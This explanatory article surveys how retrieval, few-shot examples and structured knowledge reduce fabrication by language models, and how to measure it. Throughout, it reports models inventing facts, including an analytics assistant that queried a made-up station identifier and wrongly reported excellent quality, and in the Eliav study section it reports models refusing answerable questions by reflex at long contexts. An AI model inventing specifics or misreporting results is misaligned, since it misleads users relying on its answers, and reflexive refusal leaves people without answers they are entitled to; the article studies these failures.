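# Reducing fabrication by language models: how retrieval, few-shot examples and structured knowledge compare

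## Fabrication and the three ways of grounding a model

A fabrication is a specific claim in a language model's output that neither the supplied material nor the world supports, such as a reference to a nonexistent journal article or part number. It is one form of hallucination, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as fluent, grammatical text that is factually wrong or unsupported by external evidence. People who need reliable specifics from a model commonly try to ground it, which means tying its output to material outside its weights, the numbers set by training. They give it retrieved documents, worked examples, or domain knowledge in machine-readable form.

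### What a model does when it lacks a fact

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the context and the model's parametric knowledge. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, the question and any documents. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights alone. The process produces a likely next token even when neither contains the relevant fact. Even if the weights don't firmly link a part to its standard, they still capture what standard numbers generally look like. After "ISO", a short run of digits is far more likely than anything else, so the model produces a plausible number.

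In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

Their explanation begins with a lower bound on errors. Picture a classifier that sorts plausible statements into valid and erroneous, and test it on an even mix of the two. Any language model can do this job: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible erroneous statements. Write err_iiv for the classifier's error rate and err for the rate at which the model generates errors. Then

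err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, keeps δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is also small, since each right date has 364 wrong ones. No pattern helps the model work out a birthday missing from the training data, so err_iiv is large and the model must make errors. A related result is that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least a fifth of them. The number of a standard is a similar fact, since nothing about a screw implies the digits 4762.

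Some accounts go further and call hallucination inevitable. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sets out a proof that any computable language model will err on some computable task. But the proof allows only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" never counts as an acceptable reply. A model that always gave that reply would be useless, but as Kalai and colleagues note, it would make no errors. So although gaps in a model's knowledge are unavoidable, the proof does not show that a model must fill them with inventions.

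A model can instead abstain, by declining to answer or saying that the information is missing. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage abstention. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who tune models to such tests will get models that guess.

Research on the internal workings of models suggests that they have a mechanism for declining to answer, but that it is often overridden. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in the company's Claude models that produces "can't answer" by default, and a competing signal that switches the circuit off when a name is familiar. The signal can misfire when the name is familiar but nothing else about the person is, and the model then writes a plausible answer. The researchers activated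 the signal artificially and got the model to state that an unknown person, "Michael Batkin", plays chess.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a different arrangement in ten smaller models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model began its reply, they compared its highest score for any token that begins an answer with its highest score for any token that begins an abstention. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and later ones pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly. On questions that had no answer, or whose supporting text was missing, the answer score was still higher 27% of the time on average, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, so the models had usable information about whether a question could be answered,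 but often answered anyway.

The strongest current models have the same gaps, though some guess far less. In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, measured as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. The model that recalls the most facts is therefore not necessarily the one that most readily abstains instead of guessing.

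### Fabrication and its neighbours

Three other errors look much like fabrication. To illustrate them, suppose a model has to name the standard for a hexagon socket head cap screw, the kind that an Allen key tightens. The international standard is ISO 4762. Its current edition, ISO's *Hexagon socket head cap screws* (2004), covers coarse-threaded screws from M1.6 to M64, and ISO confirmed it in July 2023.

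- "ISO 4762-3" is a fabrication. ISO 4762 has no numbered parts.
- "ISO 7380-1" is a wrong answer. The standard exists, but it covers button head screws.
- "ISO 4762, which stops at M36" is a misreading, if the context included the correct range. Alansari and Luqman call this context inconsistency.
- "DIN 912" is an outdated fact. DIN's *Hexagon socket head cap screws (modified version of ISO 4762)* (1983) was the German standard for this type of screw until DIN superseded it in February 1998.

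The distinction matters because a remedy can replace one kind of error with another. A model that is given documents can misread them, and if one of them is an old catalogue, the model may faithfully repeat an outdated designation such as DIN 912.

These distinctions are not always clear. Because every calendar date exists, the output alone does not show whether a false birthday was invented or confused with someone else's. References are easier to classify because a cited work either exists or does not, but sloppy entries still require a rule. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education research, counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains verifiably fabricated details and repeated manual searches find no matching publication. An entry that omits the authors or the venue but is otherwise correct counts as incomplete.

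Some definitions of hallucination also include true statements. Alansari and Luqman use "extrinsic hallucination" for any addition that is not in the source text, even if it is accurate. An accurate addition is not a fabrication, because facts outside the source text support it.

An invented identifier can do more harm than an invented sentence when software acts on it. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an assistant in an analytics platform built on simulated factories. The assistant had to report on defects at a bonding station, and it queried the database for station "BOND-1". The station's real identifier was S4, so the query returned no rows, and the assistant reported excellent quality for the station with the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

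### The scale of the problem

The largest measurement so far concerns scientific references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They searched for each cited title in two large bibliographic databases and matched 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove entries that did not look like academic works, repaired badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search of Google Scholar reduced this further.

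Unmatched references existed before anyone used language models, because databases have gaps and authors make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the rate up to late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They extended the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

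Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative, with good reason. The method detects only titles that do not exist, so it misses real works cited for claims they do not make, which the researchers believe to be more common. However, the estimate assumes that ordinary errors and unindexed works made up the same share of all references as before. It also applies only to references in aggregate and cannot show that any particular one is fabricated. The link to language models is a correlation, though a consistent one, as fields and papers with more signs of machine-written prose had more citations to nonexistent titles.

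Few of the affected papers are entirely fake. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Most likely, authors accept a list of mostly real suggestions without checking each one. Peer review catches few of these errors. Among the non-existent references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% remained in the published version.

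Other counts also show that the problem is widespread. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the audit by Zhao and colleagues with a second audit, of 125.6 million references, and reaches the same conclusion, but warns that false positives and real but unindexed works affect both audits.

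Zhao and colleagues remark that the rise continued while retrieval systems improved. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because the audit used finished reference lists with no record of which tool produced them, and the use of language models grew over the same period.

### Three approaches to one request

Take the request "Which standard covers this part, and what is its number?" for an M8 hexagon socket head cap screw. With no help, the model receives only this:

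> Part: hexagon socket head cap screw, M8, coarse thread. Which standard covers this part, and what is its number?

The answer then depends on parametric knowledge. A good model will probably be right about such a common screw but may be wrong about an obscure valve fitting.

**Retrieval.** In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system looks through a collection for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context:

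> ISO 4762:2004 covers hexagon socket head cap screws with coarse thread, sizes M1.6 to M64.
>
> Part: hexagon socket head cap screw, M8, coarse thread. Which standard covers this part, and what is its number?

Retrieval puts the fact in the prompt, and the model has to find it and copy it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, training the retriever and the text generator together. Most later systems skip the joint training and use the simpler method in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), where an off-the-shelf search system fetches text and a program adds it to the question. Whether that text contains enough information to answer the question is a separate issue, which researchers call sufficient context.

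**Few-shot prompting.** Here the context contains a few worked examples of the task:

> Part: plain washer, large series, product grade C. Standard: ISO 7093-2.
>
> Part: bracket made to a customer's drawing. Standard: not known from the information given.
>
> Part: hexagon socket head cap screw, M8, coarse thread. Standard:

The number 4762 does not appear in this text. The examples show the form of a good answer, and the second shows that the model may abstain, but it must still get the fact from its weights. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly describes few-shot examples as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) built on earlier work to establish few-shot prompting with GPT-3. It typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples without changing its weights.

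**Structured knowledge.** This means domain facts or rules in machine-readable form, such as a list of valid codes, a knowledge graph (facts stored as links between named entities) or an ontology (a formal description of a domain's classes, their relations and the rules they obey). One way to use it is to put a record in the context:

> class: hexagon socket head cap screw | standard: ISO 4762 | edition: 2004 | status: current | older standard: DIN 912, withdrawn
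>
> Part: hexagon socket head cap screw, M8, coarse thread. Which standard covers this part, and what is its number?

A record of this kind can include details that a retrieved paragraph may omit. For instance, *Machine-interpretable Engineering Design Standards for Valve Specification* (2025) describes an ontology with a property that links a component to the edition of the standard that defines it, so that engineers can check they have the right version.

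The other way is to leave the request unchanged and restrict the reply. The program accepts only answers from a fixed list, such as ISO 4762, ISO 7380-1, ISO 7093-2 and "none of these". It either checks the finished answer or uses constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden tokens during generation. This rules out "ISO 4762-3", but the program can still accept "ISO 7380-1", which is on the list but wrong for this screw. In Chethan's experiment, Qwen3-32B made up 43% of the identifiers in 72 database calls with free-text parameters, and none when an ontology limited the values. The result comes from a single model, and the limit itself guarantees that no identifiers are invented. The result doesn't show how often the model chose the right station.

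Retrieval gives the model facts, and few-shot examples give it a pattern of behaviour. Structured knowledge can supply facts, limit what the model may output, or do both.

### Where the approaches overlap

Real systems combine these methods. The examples in a few-shot prompt can come from a search. *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026), an entry in a contest on building ontologies with language models, describes methods that retrieve the training examples most similar to each new case, and adds a filter that restricts output to a fixed vocabulary. A retriever can also search a knowledge graph. *GEMS-RAG* (2026) turns the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, a large engineering standard, into a graph that links its drawings to its written rules, and retrieves from the graph to answer questions.

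Labels such as "RAG" and "knowledge graph" are therefore too loose for a comparison. The description of each arm (one condition of the comparison, such as the same model with retrieval) has to state what the model received and what limits applied to its output. If a graph only adds sentences to the context, the arm tests a way of supplying facts, and its result doesn't show the effect of enforced limits. If the retrieved passages are solved cases, the retrieval arm is partly a few-shot arm.

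Small differences in wording also matter. In the prompts above, only the few-shot version contains a reply that admits ignorance. If the few-shot arm produces fewer invented numbers, that reply may be the cause, and it might have helped the retrieval arm just as much.

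## Counting fabrications: what to measure and how to score it

To find out whether a remedy reduces fabrication, a tester has to count fabrications and choose what to divide the count by. That choice can reverse the ranking of two systems.

### Three rates from the same replies

Suppose three systems each receive 100 requests for the number of a standard, and every reply is a correct answer, a fabricated answer or an abstention. The figures below are made up for illustration. A "miss" is any request the system did not answer correctly.

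| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 | 45 | 74 |
| Fabricated answers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Abstentions | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Fabrications per request | 0% | 5% (5 of 100) | 6% (6 of 100) |
| Fabrications per answer given | no answers | 10% (5 of 50) | 7.5% (6 of 80) |
| Fabrications per miss | 0% | 9% (5 of 55) | 23% (6 of 26) |

Fabrications per request measure how many inventions a user can expect from a given amount of work, and B does slightly better than C. Fabrications per answer measure how likely a given answer is to be invented. C does better on this rate because it gives many more correct answers alongside its six fabrications. Fabrications per miss measure how often a system invents something when it could have abstained, and B does clearly better.

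All three rates are legitimate, but any of them can mislead if reported alone. System A, for example, never fabricates but is useless. A fabrication rate should therefore be reported with the numbers of correct answers and abstentions, so that readers can work out all three rates and decide how much each outcome matters to them. Moving from B to C adds 29 correct answers and one fabrication, which is worthwhile unless one invented number does more harm than 29 correct ones do good.

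The per-miss rate can be misleading when used to compare remedies. A system with 98 correct answers and two fabrications has a per-miss rate of 100%, because both misses are fabrications. A remedy also changes which requests are misses. If retrieval supplies most of the facts that a model lacks, the remaining misses are mostly requests for which the search failed, so the rates with and without retrieval describe different sets of requests.

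Some real replies are wrong without being fabricated, like ISO 7380-1 for a hexagon socket head cap screw, and need their own row in the table. Many replies also contain several specifics, so the tester has to choose between counting answers and counting claims. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, worked with 916 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the passages that the source text does not support. A detector had flagged these answers as suspect, so the share of bad ones is unusually high. About 81% of the answers contained at least one marked passage, but only 17% of the individual claims that the researchers could locate in the same answers overlapped one.

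### The rates on a public benchmark

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a recall test from the company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its hallucination rate is a per-miss rate, the share of misses that are incorrect answers. In the current version, 1.1, misses also include partial answers and questions not attempted. Every incorrect answer counts as a hallucination, so the rate mixes fabrications with ordinary mistakes.

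The benchmark's main measure is a net score from −100 to 100 that rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones and treats abstentions as neutral. A score of 0 means as many incorrect answers as correct ones. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

These figures are enough to reconstruct the others if the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it answered about 22% of all requests incorrectly, which is about 69% of its misses (the requests it did not answer correctly). Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11%, together with its net score, implies about 59% correct and 5% wrong. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about nine more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more incorrect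 ones. Carbon has the higher net score because an incorrect answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds. A user who checks every answer anyway might reasonably prefer Fable.

People easily mistake the per-miss rate for a share of all questions. The article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but it reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which add up to more than 100%. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

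The benchmark also has a real counterpart to system A. For the previous version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. The model has only about a billion parameters and did not appear among the leaders for accuracy or net score. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to only about 1%, which a model can achieve by declining nearly everything.

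The best net score rose from 4.8 when the benchmark appeared in November 2025 to 54 a year later. It rose even though version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Publishing some of the questions seems to have made little difference to scores. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

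Since AA-Omniscience tests what models know unaided, it cannot show whether a model that has the relevant documents will stick to them.

### Finding facts and inventing them

A model with documents in its context has to find the facts they contain and avoid inventing others. A model that is good at one of these tasks is not necessarily good at the other. The best evidence for this comes from two studies by JV Roig of the company Kamiwaza AI.

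The first, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025), introduced a method called RIKER. It starts with the answers and generates documents from them, whereas most tests start with documents and pay people to extract the answers. A program fills a database with fictional people, companies, properties and contracts, then uses templates, not a language model, to turn the records into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. All the documents draw on the same records, so an agent who closes a lease in one document can appear in a staff evaluation in another. Because the facts are fictional, a model cannot know them from training, and the tester can generate a new set if an old one leaks.

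RIKER has twelve levels of question in three groups:

- Levels 1 to 4 ask for facts in a single document, such as the monthly rent in a lease.
- Levels 5 to 10 require the model to combine documents, for instance to count a landlord's leases.
- Levels 11 and 12 are probes for fabrication. Level 11 asks about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents, with names from the same pool as the real ones. Level 12 asks for an optional detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.

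Roig's "grounding" score, taken from levels 1 to 4, measures how well a model finds facts stated in the documents. The "fabrication" score is the error rate on levels 11 and 12, which measures how often the model invents facts that the documents don't contain. Both scores exclude questions that require combining information, because a wrong total could come from a missed document or from bad arithmetic.

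The second study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), used the method on 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Roig put the whole document collection into the context, with no search step, and tested contexts of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, although only 11 models could take the longest. Each model ran eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The experiment processed 172 billion tokens in all.

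These five models show the pattern at 32,000 tokens. Each figure comes from whichever temperature gave the best result on that measure.

| Model | Stated facts found | Absent facts invented |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.2% | 5.1% |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B are almost equally good at finding facts, but Llama invented answers to half of the unanswerable probes and GLM to about one in thirty. A test with only answerable questions would have given them nearly the same scores. GLM found 91% of the stated facts, so its low fabrication rate is not due to a general reluctance to answer.

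The median model invented answers to about a quarter of the probes. Model size did not reliably predict fabrication. Llama 3.1 fabricated on 40% of probes with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. Roig infers that resistance to fabrication comes from training rather than scale. That is plausible, since the GLM models all did well at this length, but the study did not examine the models' training.

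Fabrication rates usually rose with context length. GLM 4.6's rate went from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000, and no model stayed below 10% at the longest length. A rate measured on short contexts may therefore not hold for a system that gives the model hundreds of pages.

The broad contrast held in both studies. In the first, also at 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air found 84% of stated facts and invented 7% of absent ones, while Llama 3.1 70B found 78% and invented 40%. The exact rates varied more between studies. The first study asked 300 questions, half of them probes, about a collection of 128,000 tokens. It measured fabrication rates of 2.1% for GLM 4.5 and 17.3% for DeepSeek V3.1, although both found over 95% of stated facts. At the same length in the second study, their best rates were 3.2% and 7.4%, a much smaller gap.

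The questions, the temperature settings and the software that runs the model may each explain part of the difference. At 32,000 tokens and a temperature of zero, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 14.4% of probes on one set of servers and 6.4% on another. Roig suspects that the servers ran different versions of the same program. No other model's rate differed this much between servers, but anyone who compares models should record the software version.

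The number of probes also matters. Qwen3-Next's fabrication rate was 41% in the first study's main test at 32,000 tokens, but 10% at 128,000 tokens and 7% in the second study at 32,000 tokens. The 41% figure comes from about eleven probes, and Roig attributes it to that small number. Running the probes eight times did not solve the problem, because repetition measures only how consistent a model is on those questions.

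Both studies have the same author and method, and nobody has independently replicated them with another test. They also cover only open-weight models available by the end of 2025.

### A study that found no fabrication

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, obtained a very different result, with no fabrications in 5,760 replies to questions about absent facts. The design looks similar to Roig's. A program generated the "Book of Veyra", a text about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures. Eliav gave portions of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models. Each portion came in four formats, from plain text to tables.

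The probes differ, however, because Eliav asked for an unstated property of something the text does describe, while many of Roig's probes concern a person or company with no entry at all. A model can see that a star system's property is missing by reading the few lines of its entry, but to establish that a name is absent it has to rule out the entire collection. Roig's documents also contain tempting substitutes. When one lease has no pet deposit, a model can borrow the figure from another lease that may have one. The Book of Veyra leaves less to borrow because its entries follow a fixed list of properties for each kind of thing, so a property missing from one star system is probably missing from all of them.

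The two researchers also tested different models. Eliav's include recent commercial ones, which may fabricate less. Neither study used the other's probes, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the models.

A third possibility is that the models were refusing indiscriminately. The scoring counts any refusal of an absent-fact question as correct, and Eliav acknowledges that this cannot distinguish a model that checked the text from one that refuses by reflex. The models also refused many questions of another type, which contained a false statement, such as a wrong diameter for a star, and asked the model to confirm it. The text gave the right figure, so the model should have corrected the mistake. Claude Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens but 90% of them at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 79% at 512,000.

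Reflexive refusal could therefore largely explain why the models invented nothing at long lengths, but not at short ones. They also invented nothing at 2,000 tokens, where they were clearly willing to answer. All five found nearly every stated fact at that length, and four refused fewer than 4% of the questions with a false statement.

The figure of 5,760 also overstates how much Eliav tested. Eliav used 120 distinct questions, 20 at each of six lengths, and repeated each three times in four formats across the models that could handle that length. By a common rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. That limit is 0.05% for 5,760 trials and 2.5% for 120. The proper limit is somewhere between the two, depending on how similarly the models respond to the same question.

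So the zero does not contradict Roig's results. It shows that some current models handle one relatively easy kind of absent fact well. A thorough test needs several kinds of absent fact, mixed with answerable questions to catch models that refuse indiscriminately. In the standards example, a tester could ask about a part that does not exist, a real part whose record is missing from the context, and a detail missing from a listed part's record.

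Fabrications are harder to count when a test uses real parts instead of a fictional world, because the model may already know the answer. If the record for the hexagon socket head cap screw is missing, a model may still reply "ISO 4762" from parametric knowledge. That reply is not a fabrication, even if it breaks an instruction to use only the documents, so the tester has to check replies against both the documents and real-world facts.

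### Deciding whether a reply is a fabrication

The most direct way to check identifiers and references is to look them up in a registry. A program searches a catalogue of standards, a parts database or a bibliographic index and flags whatever is missing, as Zhao and colleagues did in their audit of references. The check takes little effort, and the result is easy to verify. However, as in that audit, gaps in the registry make real items look invented, and a wrong answer passes if the item exists. A lookup doesn't help with dates or quantities, because almost any value exists.

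When the tester already knows the right answer, a program can compare it with the reply. RIKER does this with exact matching for names, numerical comparison for amounts and set comparison for lists, where order does not matter. The same reply always gets the same score, but the rules need care. An exact match for "ISO 4762" would reject "DIN EN ISO 4762", the designation of the German edition. The program also has to recognise the many ways a model can abstain. If a lease has no pet clause and the model gives the pet deposit as "$0", someone has to decide whether to count that as "not applicable" or as an invented amount.

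RIKER's questions specify an answer format, such as a number alone or a line that begins "Final answer", to make matching easier. Such rules can favour one of the methods being compared, for example if its prompt already includes answers in the required format.

Broken replies also belong in a separate row, because counting them as abstentions would overstate the model's caution, and counting them as errors would overstate how often it fabricates. Roig found that some models fell into endless repetition, especially with long contexts and a temperature of zero. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 14% of its replies at a temperature of zero, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1.

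Free-flowing text can't be scored with a registry or an answer key, but one option is to split each answer into small factual claims and check each against evidence. The VERIFY method, from Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues in *FactBench*, searches the web and labels each piece of content as supported, unsupported or undecidable. The undecidable label is valuable because failing to find evidence doesn't prove that a claim is invented. When the only evidence is a source document, as in RAGTruth, accurate additions can also count as unsupported.

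Mulakkayala and colleagues measured how accurate such checking is. They used a simple program to split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. They then gave a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, each claim with the source text and asked whether the source supported the claim. They treated a claim as unsupported if "Yes" had less than half of the combined probability the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

The researchers could compare 6,921 of these claims with the human markings. The checker flagged 2,584 claims, including 86% of those that people had marked, but people had marked only 40% of the claims it flagged. Counting every flagged claim as unsupported would give a rate of 37%, compared with 17% from the human markings. Flagging a claim only if "Yes" had less than a tenth of the probability still gave a rate of 30%. The checker was much better at ranking claims by how doubtful they were, so it is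 more useful for directing human reviewers than for estimating a rate.

The other option for free text is a judge model, which reads a whole answer and decides whether it contains anything unsupported. The same study gave identical instructions to three judges, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B. To test whether repairing the answers helped, the researchers made three edited versions of each. They deleted the unsupported claims in one, replaced them with source text where possible in another, and had a model rewrite them in the third.

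Qwen flagged unsupported content in 65.2% of the rewritten answers, Llama in 70.5% and Gemma in 97.7%. A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that a third of the answers were clean or that almost none were. The apparent benefit of repair varied just as much. Deleting claims lowered the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points when measured with Qwen, 26 with Llama and 4 with Gemma.

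Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 between pairs of judges. Agreement with the human labels on the original answers was also weak, at 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. The judges' main error was rejecting answers that people had marked as clean. Of these 176 answers, Qwen accepted 26%, Llama 22% and Gemma 2%.

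That last result probably makes the judges look worse than they would on ordinary text. The 176 clean answers were in the sample only because the detector had wrongly flagged them, so they were likely to be harder than most. The human annotators may have missed some errors too. All three judges are old by the standards of late 2026. So are the nine models tested in *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and Bugueño, 2025), which were about 50% accurate at telling correct scientific answers from false ones. Newer judges may do better, but a tester has to check that on the task at hand.

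The three judges did agree on the order of the repairs. All of them found the least unsupported content after deletion, more after replacement with source text, more again after rewriting, and the most in the untouched answers. A judge can therefore be useful for ranking arms even when its absolute rates are unreliable. But the ranking, like a fabrication rate reported without a count of abstentions, can favor arms that give shorter answers, because they contain less for a judge to mark as unsupported. Deletion kept only 64% of the original text, and rewriting kept 80%. When replies are long, the number of claims in each arm should be reported beside the rate.

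Where a registry or answer key exists, it is a better choice than a judge model. If a judge model is necessary, people should label a random sample of replies from every arm without knowing which arm produced them. Comparing their labels with the judge's shows whether the judge is stricter on one arm than another and gives the error rates needed for a statistical correction. The sample should include replies the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise it won't reveal the fabrications the judge missed.

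## Setting up the retrieval arm: what retrieval fixes and where it fails

Retrieval prevents a fabrication only if the search finds text containing the missing fact and the model uses it. A retrieval arm therefore tests the retrieval software as well as the model, and a fault at any step can make retrieval look ineffective.

### The pipeline step by step

Suppose a manufacturer wants a model to name the standard for any of its parts, and has several hundred catalogues and summaries of standards to search.

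A program first splits the documents into chunks, often of a few hundred words, because whole catalogues are too long to compare with a short request. The tester chooses how large the chunks are and where to cut. A bad cut separates a fact from the thing it describes. For example, one chunk may end with the heading "Hexagon socket head cap screws" while the next begins with "ISO 4762" and nothing to identify the screw. The resulting error tends to be a real value attached to the wrong part. Repeating the heading in every chunk reduces the problem.

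The program then builds an index, a searchable store of the chunks. The tester decides which documents to include, how often to refresh them, and which labels, such as edition and status, to keep with each chunk. A stale index leads to outdated answers with genuine sources, such as "DIN 912". Labels do not catch every outdated answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools. One answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, citing a case that was still valid but described the old standard. An index that is too narrow causes refusals. Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, searched only articles by its publisher's lawyers and gave incomplete answers to 62% of queries.

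The main choice in search is between keywords and vectors. Keyword search ranks chunks by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight. It can miss a chunk about hexagon socket head cap screws if the user writes "Allen bolt". Vector search uses a model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It handles synonyms but can confuse names and codes that look alike. Many systems combine the two. For example, Setiawan (2026) gave them equal weight in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*.

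When a search confuses names, the tool often gives a fluent answer about a similar but wrong person or case. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It offered a real case that a different judge had decided. They suspect that the search matched the word "judge" and the name of the case's plaintiff, William Luther.

Many pipelines then rerank the results, using a slower model that reads the request together with each candidate chunk. The tester chooses how many candidates to rerank and how many to keep. A reranker can keep a chunk on the right topic and drop the one with the answer. The model then receives a general article on socket screws and has to supply the number itself. The output looks the same as after a failed search, so the tester needs a log of the chunks before and after reranking.

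Next, the program assembles the context. Too few chunks may leave out the fact, and too many may distract the model or, as in Roig's tests, raise its fabrication rate. A distracted model answers a slightly different question. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with and without a retrieval pipeline on 586 questions. An automated judge preferred the unaided answer on 65 of them. The researchers attributed about nine of those losses to distracting text, four to misread tables or lists, and 14 to false premises. For example, when asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, the pipeline found reports of his 2022 win and wrongly confirmed a second. On another 64 questions, the pipeline produced nothing because the search service's quota had run out. The researchers recorded those as ties, but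 they belong in a separate row with other broken replies.

The instructions tell the model whether it may use its own knowledge and what to do when the documents lack the answer. If they don't cover missing answers, the model may fill the gap, and the output will mix sourced and unsourced claims with nothing to distinguish them. If they are too strict, the model may leave out facts that the documents do contain.

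Finally, the system cites its sources, either as the model writes or in a separate pass afterwards. A citation typically fails by linking to a real document that does not support the claim. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool added citations after writing and left out overruled cases. Some statements that rested on those cases therefore had no citation, which made these unreliable claims harder to check. For identifiers, a program can catch many bad citations by checking that the cited chunk was in the context and contains the identifier.

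### Finding the cause of a fabricated answer

An invented "ISO 4762-3" looks the same whichever step failed. Three checks, made in order, find the cause:

1. Does the collection contain enough information to answer? If not, the context was bound to be insufficient, and the model answered anyway.
2. If it does, did that information reach the context? If not, the passage was not found. The fault lies in splitting, indexing, search or reranking.
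3. If it did, the model had the fact but failed to use it.

A fabrication after a failed search has two causes. The search missed the fact, and the model answered instead of abstaining. Either a better search or a more cautious model would have prevented it.

Oracle retrieval separates fabrications caused by search failures from those with other causes. The tester skips the search and gives the model a passage that is guaranteed to contain the answer. Suppose a model fabricates 12 answers to 100 answerable requests with the normal search and five with oracle passages. About seven of the 12 then come from the search, and a better search engine cannot remove the other five. Questions that the collection cannot answer have no oracle passage, so the tester has to run them separately and count how often the model abstains.

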